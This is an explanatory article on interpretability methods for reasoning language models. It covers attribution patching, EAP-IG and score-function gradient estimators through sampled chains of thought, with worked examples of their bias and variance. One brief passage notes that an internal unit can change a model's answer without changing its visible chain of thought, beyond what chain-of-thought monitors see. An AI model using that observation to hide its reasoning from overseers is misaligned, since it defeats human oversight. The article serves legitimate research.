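# How trustworthy are gradient attributions that pass through sampled chains of thought?

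## What it means to attribute a reasoned answer to parts of a model

Attribution means assigning credit for a neural network's output to the parts of the network that produced it. A language model contains thousands to millions of such parts, and an attribution gives each one a number for how much it contributed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use these numbers to choose a few parts to examine more closely, and sometimes to switch off or amplify.

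Researchers built most of these tools to explain a single predicted word. Reasoning models are harder to explain because they first work through the problem in a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words, and a random draw decides each piece of it. Asking the same question twice may therefore produce two different chains and two different answers. To attribute "the answer" to a part of the model, researchers have to decide which of the possible answers they mean, then trace the credit back through all those draws.

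### From activations to a sampled text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to a running vector at every position, called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while blocks called MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. The intermediate numbers are called activations. At the top of the stack, the model converts the last vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and involves no randomness.

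Chance enters when the scores become a token. The softmax function turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p(l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/T)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%, which gives greedy decoding. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have enough probability to derail a text. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. The set may contain one token when the continuation is obvious and around a thousand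 when many continuations are plausible.

Both settings are still in everyday use. Kimi's *Best Practices for Benchmarking* recommends a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and room for 96,000 tokens when testing Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 model on mathematics. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running that model, lists a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 (which discards nothing) or 0.95 for agent work, and up to 384,000 tokens of output.

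To write a chain of thought, the model appends each drawn token to the text and runs another forward pass to draw the next, until it has given an answer. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so an unusual draw early on can change all that follows. A complete chain with its answer is called a rollout, and the number given to it is its outcome. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carry attributions through whole chains in *From Outcome to Representation*. They score a rollout 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, but they also use its length or a grade from a separate scoring model as the outcome. Their chains on a set of competition-style mathematics problems average about 550 tokens for one small model and about 4,000 for another.

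### The parts that receive the credit

An internal unit is whichever part of the model a researcher chooses to credit. It may be a neuron, meaning one number in an activation vector, a whole attention head, or an edge, the connection through which one component's output reaches a later component. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards. A circuit is a small subset of the edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task.

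Single neurons tend to mix several concepts, which makes them awkward things to credit. A sparse autoencoder offers an alternative. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $z$ as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. In the version that Li and colleagues train, the feature activations are

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(z - b)\big)$$

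where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and a second matrix turns $f$ back into an approximation of $z$. Their dictionaries hold 24,576 features for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 65,536 for one with 8 billion, sixteen times the width of the activation vector in each case. One feature fires on explicit arithmetic, another on phrases that open a plan. The reconstruction is never perfect, so when Li and colleagues alter a feature they add the leftover error back in, to keep the rest of the vector as it was.

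### Switching a unit off and swapping it

Researchers can test directly what a unit does by ablating it, which means setting it to a reference activation, usually zero or its average over many inputs, and running the model again. Zero is simpler but riskier because, as Hanna and colleagues note, it may lie outside the range the model normally produces, and the model can then break even if the unit was unimportant.

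Activation patching is more selective. It takes two prompts that differ in one detail and copies a unit's activation from one run into the other. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should be completed with "Mary", and a corrupted version in which Mary gives the bag, so the answer becomes "John". If copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run flips the answer back to "Mary", that activation carries enough information to determine the answer. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run is a weaker test, which shows only whether the clean run does worse without its original activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the technique's other names.

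Each swap requires a forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing every head at every position in a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. The number of passes was the practical reason researchers turned to gradients.

### Gradient shortcuts

A gradient tells how fast a quantity changes when its inputs change slightly, and one backward pass through a network yields the gradient with respect to every activation at once. Nanda's attribution patching uses it to guess the result of each swap. If a unit has activation $a$ in the clean run and $a'$ in the corrupted one, and $M$ is the measured result (the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", say), then the contribution of the unit is approximately

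$$(a - a') \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass now cover every unit. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of 30,000 in the GPT-2 XL example. He also found that the estimate is decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses, followed by real patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways it misses important units and likewise proposed it as a filter before activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the formula to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and this version is called edge attribution patching (EAP). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses the method to score model components.

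Its best-known weakness is a flat gradient. Suppose the result rises with a unit's activation up to 1 and then levels off, and the activation happens to be 3. Ablating the unit to zero costs a full point. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the formula gives the unit no credit at all. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to credit input features, repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the reference activation to the actual one:

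$$(a - r)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\big(r + \alpha(a - r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. Its average is one third, and multiplying that by 3 recovers the full point.

Hanna and colleagues combined edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the corrupted prompt into those of the clean one in a few steps (five in their experiments), take the gradient at each step, and multiply the average gradient by the difference in the edge's activation between the two prompts. On many of their six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits built from these scores preserved the model's behaviour better than EAP circuits did, although circuits built from actual patching sometimes beat both. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists EAP-IG among the current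 ways to score edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher call it the state of the art in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), and propose weighting each gradient by how far the activation actually moves during that step.

### Why a random draw stops the gradient

All of this assumes a single forward pass, in which the result is a smooth function of the activations. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG also require a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one. Two chains of thought seldom line up after the first few tokens, so a fixed reference activation, such as zero, is the more natural choice for long rollouts.

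The deeper obstacle is sampling itself. To sample a token, a computer can lay the probabilities end to end on a line of length 1, pick a random point $u$ on it, and take the token whose stretch contains $u$. Suppose "yes" occupies the first 0.6 of the line and "no" the rest, and a small change in some activation lengthens the "yes" stretch to 0.601. The token changes from "no" to "yes" only if $u$ falls between 0.6 and 0.601, which happens in about one draw in a thousand. For a fixed $u$, the derivative of the token with respect to the activation is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary, so backpropagation through the token gives no useful gradient. Greedy decoding has the same problem, because the top-scoring token also stays the same until it abruptly changes. But over many draws, the average share of "yes" rises by 0.001, and such averages change smoothly with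 the activation. The score-function estimator from reinforcement learning relies on this smoothness.

One way to attribute an answer is to hold a finished chain fixed, feed it back in as ordinary text and differentiate the log-probability of the answer. This is legitimate, but it measures a unit's influence on the answer *given that text* and leaves out its influence on the text itself. A unit that prompts the model to check its arithmetic halfway through would get little credit for the check, because the check is already in the text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) deliberately works on a given chain and assigns credit to pieces of its text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain cannot support causal claims about a reasoning model, and instead regenerates the text from chosen points,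 with 100 rollouts per sentence in the main study. It also credits sentences rather than internal units, but its argument applies equally to units, because a reasoning model computes a distribution over chains.

### The target quantity

The quantity worth estimating is therefore an average over that distribution. A unit has a different activation at every step of every chain, so "changing the unit" has to mean applying a rule throughout the rollout. Let $\alpha$ slide unit $i$ at each step between its reference activation ($\alpha = 0$) and the activation it would otherwise have had ($\alpha = 1$), and let $J_i(\alpha)$ be the expected outcome over all the chains the model could then write. The target quantity for an ablation is

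$$\Delta_i = J_i(1) - J_i(0)$$

If the model answers a question correctly in 60% of rollouts with the unit intact and in 50% without it, $\Delta_i$ is 0.10. A gradient method estimates the slope of $J_i$. The slope at $\alpha = 1$ gives the effect of a small change to the unit, while the slope averaged along the path from removed to intact approximates the full effect, $\Delta_i$. Claims about a whole task also require averaging over questions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that this population value should be kept separate from the score a researcher computes from a finite dataset, a distinction that most work on circuits leaves implicit.

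Once the target is fixed, we can separately ask whether an attribution's estimate is correct on average, how much it varies, and whether the target is the right quantity for the causal question being asked.

An estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, and more data does not fix this. The flat gradient above, for example, is zero however many times it is calculated. Top-p sampling causes a subtler problem. A small change in an activation can push a token out of the permitted set, which makes its probability jump to zero. Li and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.8, but they derive their gradient under the usual smoothness assumptions, which a truncated distribution satisfies only between these jumps.

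Even when estimates are right on average, they scatter if each uses only a few rollouts. Moonshot AI recommends 32 runs per problem on the AIME mathematics competition just to measure accuracy. In the 60-versus-50 example, 32 rollouts per condition give the difference a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than the effect of 0.10. This is the error for a single unit, in a case where there is enough compute to run the ablation.

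Whether the target fits the causal question depends on what the questioner wants to know. The choice of reference activation matters because setting a unit to zero may mainly show how the model behaves when damaged. The treatment of randomness also matters when someone asks whether a particular correct rollout would still have been correct without the unit. For the parallel case of a changed prompt, Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends simply running the model again. Other researchers hold the random noise of the original run fixed, which keeps the counterfactual output close to the original. In the 60-versus-50 example, a correct rollout has a one-in-two chance of becoming wrong with fresh draws. If the same random point decided the outcome in both runs, the chance would be one in six. $\Delta_i$ is 0.10 on either reading, so it is safe to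 use for the model's accuracy on the question, but it doesn't determine how much that one correct answer depended on the unit.

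## Carrying a gradient through sampled tokens

Running a model many times with a unit intact and many times without it would estimate the target quantity for that unit. A gradient could cover every unit at once, but this requires a way to differentiate an average over random texts using only the texts the model samples. Ronald Williams gave one in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) and named it REINFORCE. It is also called the score-function estimator. The reinforcement learning methods that train reasoning models descend from it and use it to adjust the model's weights. For attribution, researchers hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to a unit inside the model instead.

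### The derivation

Let a gate $z$, like $\alpha$ in the definition of the target quantity, range from 0 (unit removed) to 1 (unit intact). The model replaces the activation $h$ that the unit would otherwise have with $r + z(h - r)$, where $r$ is the unit's reference activation.

Write $\tau$ for a rollout, $p_z(\tau)$ for its probability with the gate at $z$, and $R(\tau, z)$ for its outcome. The outcome may depend on the gate as well as on the text. This happens when a researcher scores a chain by the probability the model then assigns to the correct answer, instead of letting the model draw an answer and marking it right or wrong. The expected outcome is

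$$J(z) = \sum_\tau p_z(\tau)\, R(\tau, z)$$

The sum runs over every text the model could write within its length limit, a finite but astronomically large number. Since $z$ appears twice in each term, the product rule gives two sums:

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \sum_\tau p_z(\tau)\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial z} + \sum_\tau R\,\frac{\partial p_z(\tau)}{\partial z}$$

The first is an average weighted by probability, so a handful of sampled rollouts can estimate it. The second is not, because each term carries the *change* in a probability where the weight should be. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\partial \log p/\partial z = (1/p)\,\partial p/\partial z$, which means that $\partial p/\partial z$ equals $p$ times $\partial \log p/\partial z$. Substituting this puts the missing weight back. A chain's probability is a product over its tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, so its logarithm is a sum, and the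 result is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial z}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\log p_z(a_t \mid a_{<t})\right]$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and all tokens before step $t$. The first term is the direct part: the unit's effect on the outcome with the text held fixed. The second is the part that acts by changing the text. The lecture notes *Policy Gradients*, hosted by Stanford University, derive the second term for any agent acting in an environment, and show that the environment's own randomness drops out because it does not depend on the quantity being varied. The same is true of a language model that consults a search engine halfway through its reasoning. The search results affect everything that follows, but the probability of getting them, given the query, doesn't contain $z$.

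For a token $l$ drawn by softmax at temperature $T$, the derivative has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(l)}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{\partial u_l}{\partial z} - \sum_k p(k)\,\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial z}\right)$$

The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the gate is how much the gate raises that token's logit, minus the probability-weighted average of how much it raises the logits of all possible tokens. Over many draws, these differences average to zero. The unit therefore gets no credit, on average, for an outcome that is the same whatever the model writes, as one would want.

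The researcher samples a rollout, records its outcome, and feeds the finished text back into the model. One forward pass gives the log-probability of every token in the text. Backpropagating from the sum of these log-probabilities gives a derivative for each gate in the model, and the researcher multiplies these derivatives by the outcome and averages over rollouts. This procedure never differentiates a random draw, because it treats the sampled tokens as constants. Information about what else the model might have written comes from the other rollouts.

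### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose the chain of thought is a single token $a$, which is 1 with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and 0 otherwise. We can vary the token's logit $z$, which is currently 0, so $p$ is 0.5. The model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if the token is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0.

Ordinary calculus gives the answer to aim for. The expected outcome is $0.3 + 0.6p$, and $p$ changes at a rate of $p(1-p) = 0.25$, so the derivative is $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. The estimator gets there without anyone having to know the 0.9 and the 0.3. The derivative of the log-probability is $1 - p = 0.5$ when the token is 1 and $-p = -0.5$ when it is 0, which leaves four kinds of rollout:

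| Token | Answer | Share of rollouts | Outcome times derivative of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.45 | +0.5 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | right | 0.15 | −0.5 |
| 0 | wrong | 0.35 | 0 |

The average is $0.45 \times 0.5 - 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, but no single rollout gives a value near 0.15. This scatter is the estimator's main practical problem.

Suppose the unit also affects the answer directly, raising the probability of a correct one at a rate of 0.05 whichever token the model wrote. The true derivative is then 0.20. A researcher who stores a chain, feeds it back in and differentiates the probability of the correct answer will get 0.05, a quarter of the true value, however many chains she averages over. Her estimate can also have the wrong sign. If the direct effect were −0.05, the unit would look harmful on the fixed text, even though it would still raise the expected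 outcome at a rate of 0.10.

Where the 0.05 appears in the formula depends on how the outcome is defined. If the outcome is the *probability* of a correct answer, the 0.05 is in the direct part. If the model samples its answer and the outcome is 1 or 0, the outcome depends only on the text, so the direct part is zero. The answer is then one more sampled token, and its log-probability belongs in the sum, where it contributes $0.45 \times 0.05/0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.05/0.3$, which is again 0.05. Leaving the answer token out of the sum would give 0.15, and including it while also adding the derivative of the answer's probability would count the 0.05 twice and give 0.25.

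### Methods that keep the chain fixed

Several recent attribution methods for reasoning models deliberately hold the text fixed. They credit words or sentences instead of internal units, but the choice of target is the same. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores a complete response, including its reasoning, its answer and the marker that ends it. It then masks chosen words in the prompt and measures how much the log-probability of the stored response falls. To divide this drop among the masked words, it works backwards through the network using secant slopes, which connect each operation's value in the masked run to its value in the original run. The ordinary derivative, or tangent slope, would describe only a tiny change. Because the method uses secants, the words' contributions add up exactly to the measured drop. A negative contribution means that the word counted against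 the response.

Liang and colleagues compare DeltaTrace most closely with FlashTrace, from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. Older tools for tracing an answer back tend to stop at the model's intermediate reasoning. FlashTrace follows importance through that reasoning to the original input, and it handles a whole span of words at once, which makes it more than 130 times faster than previous methods. The deletion score tests whether deleting the words ranked as important makes the response improbable, and lower is better. On 100 mathematics problems, Liang and colleagues report a score of 0.23 for DeltaTrace and 0.35 for FlashTrace. By the same score, FlashTrace did better on retrieval tasks that require finding several keys at once, and DeltaTrace did better on those that require finding several values of one key.

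These are good tests of whether a method finds what it is designed to find. But the deletion test also scores the stored response, so a method could pass it perfectly without providing any information about what the model would have written instead.

The score-function estimator multiplies the outcome by the derivative of the full response's log-probability. Attributing the log-probability of a stored response computes this derivative but leaves out the outcome. In the toy case, it would credit the unit with +0.5 whenever the token was 1 and −0.5 whenever it was 0, and the average would be zero. A unit that strongly favours "therefore" over "so" could get a large attribution in every transcript without affecting any answer.

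*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes VTRACE, a similar method for models that reason about images. VTRACE builds one matrix of influences between tokens and reuses it to attribute every token in a fixed response. It improved faithfulness on both right and wrong answers, as one would expect, since its target doesn't include correctness. The paper also uses the attributions to assign credit to tokens during reinforcement learning, where the outcome does matter but comes from the training algorithm.

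AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, deletes each sentence of the prompt or the chain in turn and measures how the log-probabilities of all later sentences change. A linear regression on these changes estimates how much each sentence supported each later one. The number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of sentences, and a chain of 50 sentences takes a little over 50 passes. Regenerating the text with 100 rollouts per sentence, as in *Thought Branches*, would take 5,000 rollouts. Wei and colleagues distinguish causes inside the model, causes that act on the distribution of possible chains, and "local" causes within one given chain. They argue that local causes suit questions about a specific step that a user is looking at.

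This seems right. A lawyer who reads a model's summary of a contract may want to know which clause a particular sentence came from, and other summaries the model could have written are irrelevant to that. Someone checking whether a model used its stated reasoning or ignored it also needs the text as it stands. The direct part is informative for internal units too. If a unit changes the answer while the text stays the same, its influence bypasses everything a reader of the chain could see, and anyone who monitors a model through its chains of thought would want to know that.

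A fixed chain is the wrong target for questions about what a model tends to do, such as whether its accuracy would drop without a certain feature.

### Joining the estimator to circuit discovery

In the winter of 2025–26, interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso proposed combining the score-function estimator with EAP-IG. Each edge of the model has its own gate, which blends the edge's value on the actual text with its value on a corrupted text. The method sets all the gates to the same value, samples chains from the blended model, and estimates the gradient of the expected task loss with respect to each gate. It repeats this at several settings between 0 and 1 and adds up the gradients to get each edge's attribution. The gates could also be applied to neurons, attention heads or sparse-autoencoder features, and a separate gate for each step would show when a component matters.

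Garriga-Alonso's formula is incomplete as written. He allows the task loss to depend on the altered model's output as well as on the sampled text, so the loss itself can depend on the gates. But his gradient contains only the second term of the derivation, the loss times the derivatives of the log-probabilities. This fails in the case EAP-IG was designed for, a prompt with no sampled chain, where the loss measures how far the altered model's prediction is from the original prediction. With no sampled tokens, there are no log-probabilities to sum, and every edge gets an attribution of zero. The missing term is the average derivative of the loss with the text held fixed. If the loss only marks a sampled answer right or wrong, this term is zero and his formula is correct.

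Moving all the gates together also changes what the attributions mean. Suppose either of two units is enough for a correct answer, so the expected outcome is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$. The slope for each unit along the common path is $1 - z$, which averages to one half. Each unit therefore gets half the credit, although removing either one alone would change nothing. If the answer requires both units, the expected outcome is $z_1 z_2$ and each unit again gets half the credit, although removing either one would reduce the expected outcome from 1 to 0. The attributions add up to the effect of removing all the units, which is a sensible way to divide credit, but they equal the single-unit target $\Delta_i$ only when the units do not interact.

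Garriga-Alonso had not implemented the idea when he posted it. One obstacle was that vLLM, a standard program for fast text generation, can't blend an original and a corrupted run. The scheme also needs a corrupted counterpart for every token the model generates, and he did not specify how to make one. Integrated Policy Gradient, a working method from Li and colleagues in February 2026, combines the same two ingredients but avoids the need for corrupted tokens by setting units to a fixed reference activation. Garriga-Alonso also acknowledged that rerunning the model with and without a unit might be less noisy than the gradient.

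### When the estimate is right on average

The derivation guarantees a correct average only if the code implements the formula. Deviations from the formula are easy to miss because the program still runs and ranks the units.

The log-probabilities must come from the distribution that produced the tokens. In the earlier example of two tokens with logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and 73% at a temperature of 1. Suppose the tokens are sampled at 0.5 but the gradient is computed from the softmax at 1. A gate on the first token's logit then has a log-probability derivative of 0.27 when that token is sampled and −0.73 when it isn't. If the outcome is 1 in every rollout, the true effect is zero, but the estimate averages $0.88 \times 0.27 - 0.12 \times 0.73$, or about 0.15. More rollouts won't remove this error.

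With top-p sampling, the correct log-probability is calculated after removing the discarded tokens and rescaling the rest, which requires a record of the tokens the cut-off allowed at each step. Even then, the derivative misses the effect of a token entering or leaving the permitted set. In the toy case with a top-p of 0.8, the token 0 disappears as soon as the probability of the token 1 reaches 80%. Accuracy then jumps from 0.78 to 0.90, and the slopes on either side don't include the jump, so slopes added up along a path from removed to intact no longer equal the difference between the two ends. The simplest remedy is a top-p of 1.0, one of the recommended settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a model that people normally run with a cut-off, though, the attribution would then describe a slightly different system. Greedy decoding doesn't avoid the problem, because as the temperature falls, the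 derivative grows as $1/T$ while the draws that could go either way become ever rarer.

A subtler mismatch can arise when one program writes the chains and another computes the gradients. *Off-Policy RL* (2025) explains that in training, the model that generates text often differs from the one being differentiated, because generation lags behind the latest update or uses a different numerical precision. In attribution the weights never change, so there is no lag, but the difference in precision remains. Suppose the two programs' probabilities for each token differ at random by 0.1%. Over 4,000 tokens, their probabilities for the whole chain differ by about 6%, or by a factor of more than 50 if the errors are all in the same direction. Weighting each rollout by the ratio of the two probabilities corrects the average but adds noise.

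The chains must also come from the model with its activations altered. Each intermediate setting of the gate, on the path from removed to intact, defines a slightly different model with its own distribution of texts, so the formula requires fresh rollouts at each setting. Five settings with 32 rollouts each make 160 rollouts per question. Sampling once from the intact model and reusing those chains at every setting gives a different quantity. For a stored chain, the derivatives of the log-probability along the path add up to the chain's log-probability with the unit intact minus its log-probability without it. This is again DeltaTrace's fixed-response target, applied to a unit instead of to masked words and multiplied by the outcome.

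The toy case shows how large the error can be. Suppose removing the unit lowers the logit from 2 to 0, which reduces the chance of drawing a 1 from 88% to 50% and accuracy from 0.83 to 0.60, a true effect of 0.23. Reused chains give an estimate of 0.40, and they give 0.33 even for an outcome that is always 1. Subtracting the average outcome first, a standard step for reducing noise, brings the estimate to 0.13. The ordinary gradient at the intact model gives exactly the same value, so integrating does not improve the estimate in this example. In their appendix, Li and colleagues define the objective over chains from the altered model, but their attribution formula, read literally, averages over chains from the original one.

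Finally, the estimate has to include a unit's effect on all later tokens, which can pass through the text or through attention. An effect passes through the text when the unit changes the token at step 10 and the model reads that token at step 11. The estimate captures this effect through the outcome, which depends on everything that followed. An effect passes through attention when later positions read activations from earlier ones. A unit may leave the token at step 10 unchanged and still store something there that determines the token at step 50. Capturing this effect requires differentiating the log-probability of token 50 with respect to the activation at step 10. If the unit's only effect in the toy case were through attention, a derivative restricted to the token at the same step would give 0 instead of the true value of 0.15.

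As written, the main formula of Li and colleagues includes only the first route, because it pairs the activation at each step with the log-probability of the token at that same step. Automatic differentiation over a complete text would include both routes, unless the code treats the stored activations of earlier positions as constants, as fast generation code commonly does.

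## Why the estimate is noisy and gets noisier as chains lengthen

In the one-token case, each rollout contributes +0.5, −0.5 or 0 to the estimate of a true derivative of 0.15. The squares of these contributions also average 0.15, so the variance is 0.15 − 0.15² = 0.1275. The standard deviation is about 0.36, so the noise in one rollout is a little over twice the signal. That much noise is tolerable, but it is much worse in a chain of realistic length.

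### One outcome multiplies every token

Statisticians call the derivative of a log-probability the score, which gives the score-function estimator its name. Let $s_t$ be the score of token $t$ with respect to a unit's gate. If the outcome depends only on the finished text, a rollout of $L$ tokens contributes

$$R\,(s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_L)$$

The tokens that decided the answer and the tokens that had nothing to do with it all get multiplied by the same $R$.

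Suppose the model in the toy case writes 999 more tokens after the first. Each is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the unit affects each one's logit just as it affects the first one's. None of the added tokens affects the answer (they might be choices between "so" and "therefore"), so the true derivative is still 0.15. Suppose also that in one correct rollout, 516 of the 1,000 tokens are 1 and 484 are 0, an ordinary result for 1,000 coin flips. The estimate from that rollout is +16, about a hundred times the true value. If the counts were reversed in a correct rollout, the estimate would be −16.

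Each irrelevant token adds $\mathbb{E}[R^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(s_t)$ to the variance, which here is $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. The variance therefore grows in proportion to the number of such tokens, and the standard deviation grows with its square root:

| Tokens in the chain | True derivative | Variance per rollout | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
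| 100 | 0.15 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 150 | 12.2 |
| 4,000 | 0.15 | 600 | 24.5 |

The variances add up this way even though the tokens depend on one another. A token's score averages zero given all the tokens before it, so it is uncorrelated with the scores of earlier tokens. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the growing sum to a random walk and attributes the sudden collapses in reinforcement learning on long responses to this growth, together with the single outcome at the end.

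The noise depends on how many turns affect the outcome, as well as on the chain's length. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) studies agents that act over many turns, and calls a turn routine if the outcome has the same distribution whichever action the agent takes. A coding agent's choice of which file to patch is usually critical, while its choice to run the full test suite instead of the one failing test is usually routine. Pernot and Retault prove that routine turns contribute nothing to the expected gradient but add variance when the estimator multiplies every turn's gradient by the same outcome. An ideal estimator that knew the value of every action would give routine turns zero credit every time. Its advantage in signal-to-noise ratio (the mean of an estimate divided by its standard deviation) grows as $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of turns that are critical.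 In an artificial environment where they could set $\rho$ exactly, this rule explained 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range.

The toy case shows why the fraction matters. Suppose the answer were right whenever more than half of the 1,000 tokens came out as 1, so that every token counted a little. The true derivative would then be about 6.3 and the standard deviation about 9.2. With the same chain length, the noise would be about one and a half times the signal instead of eighty times. A long calculation in which any error makes the answer wrong may be closer to this case, while a chain that settles the answer early and then restates it at length is closer to the first.

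Dilution is a particular problem for attribution because it affects some units more than others. Suppose one unit affects only the decisive token, while another affects only the 999 irrelevant ones and so has a true effect of zero. With 32 rollouts, the standard error is 0.06 for the first unit's estimate and about 2.2 for the second's. The second unit gets the larger attribution, in absolute value, about 94% of the time. A researcher who ranks units by attribution size may therefore be ranking them mostly by how much they affect the wording.

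### Uncertain tokens matter more than length

The figure of 12.2 assumes that every token is a coin flip, but most tokens in a real chain are far more predictable. For a token with two options, whose logit the unit shifts at a rate of 1, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one option. This is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.001 when the model is 99.9% sure of one option, so it takes about 250 such tokens to produce as much variance as one coin flip.

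The usual measure of a model's uncertainty about its next token is entropy, $-\sum_k p(k) \log p(k)$, which is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated at a temperature of 1 while solving problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Just over half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, which means that the most likely token had more than 99.8% of the probability. Another 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a coin flip. These uncertain tokens were often words that begin a new step in the argument, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". The near-certain tokens tended to be the ends of words, or pieces of code and formulas.

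If 200 of the 1,000 tokens in the toy chain are coin flips, including the decisive one, and the rest are certain, the standard deviation falls from 12.2 to 5.5. The noise still grows with length as long as the share of uncertain tokens stays about the same. Pernot and Retault's result has a matching exception, because their lower bound on the noise fails if the model becomes nearly deterministic on routine turns.

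Near-certain tokens are quiet on average, but not in every rollout. Li, Xu and colleagues give a convenient formula for the squared length of the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to all the logits:

$$1 - 2\,p(y) + \sum_k p(k)^2$$

Here $y$ is the token that was drawn. If the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, the formula gives 0.000002 when it draws the likely token and almost 2 when it draws the unlikely one. The gradient with respect to the logits of a softmax is bounded, since the formula never exceeds 2, although *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) warns that rare actions can produce disproportionately large, even unbounded, gradients. A chain of 1,000 such choices will contain one unlikely token on average, and together the choices add as much variance as four 50/50 choices. If a researcher estimates the noise from a handful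 of rollouts that happen to contain few unlikely tokens, the estimate will be too low.

Ignoring the near-certain tokens would remove little noise, because they contribute so little. The noise comes largely from the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, which also seem to carry most of the useful gradient. When Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B base model using only the gradients from that 20% of tokens, it did about as well as with all tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version did better than with all tokens, by 11 percentage points on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results. High entropy doesn't show that a particular token is decisive, however, since a model can be evenly split between "so" and "therefore".

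The noise in an internal unit's attribution depends on how many uncertain tokens the unit influences. A sparse-autoencoder feature that fires at 20 positions out of 1,000 directly affects few tokens, so its attribution may be much less noisy than that of a neuron that is active throughout. This advantage shrinks if attention carries the feature's effects to later positions, because the feature then influences the tokens there too.

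### How noisy the gradients are in practice

The available measurements of this noise come from reinforcement learning, which uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights. That gradient contains the same sum of scores multiplied by the same kind of outcome, so the noise in attributions should also grow with chain length. The amount of noise may differ, because a weight gradient has millions or billions of components, while an attribution to one unit is a single number.

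*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this growth directly. It sampled 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to one mathematics question at temperature 1 and measured the squared distance of each response's gradient from the average gradient. In the last layer's attention weights, this squared distance rose in proportion to response length. If the same relationship held, lengthening chains from 550 to 4,000 tokens, the average lengths for the two models in *From Outcome to Representation*, would multiply the standard deviation by 2.7.

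Variance is proportional to length only as a trend, though. He and colleagues derive the proportionality by assuming that every token contributes about the same variance and that the tokens' contributions are uncorrelated. Using their formula for logit gradients, Li, Xu and colleagues found that responses of identical length differed widely in their total squared gradient. A longer response sometimes had a smaller total than a shorter response to the same question. This could happen if most of the longer response's tokens were near-certain.

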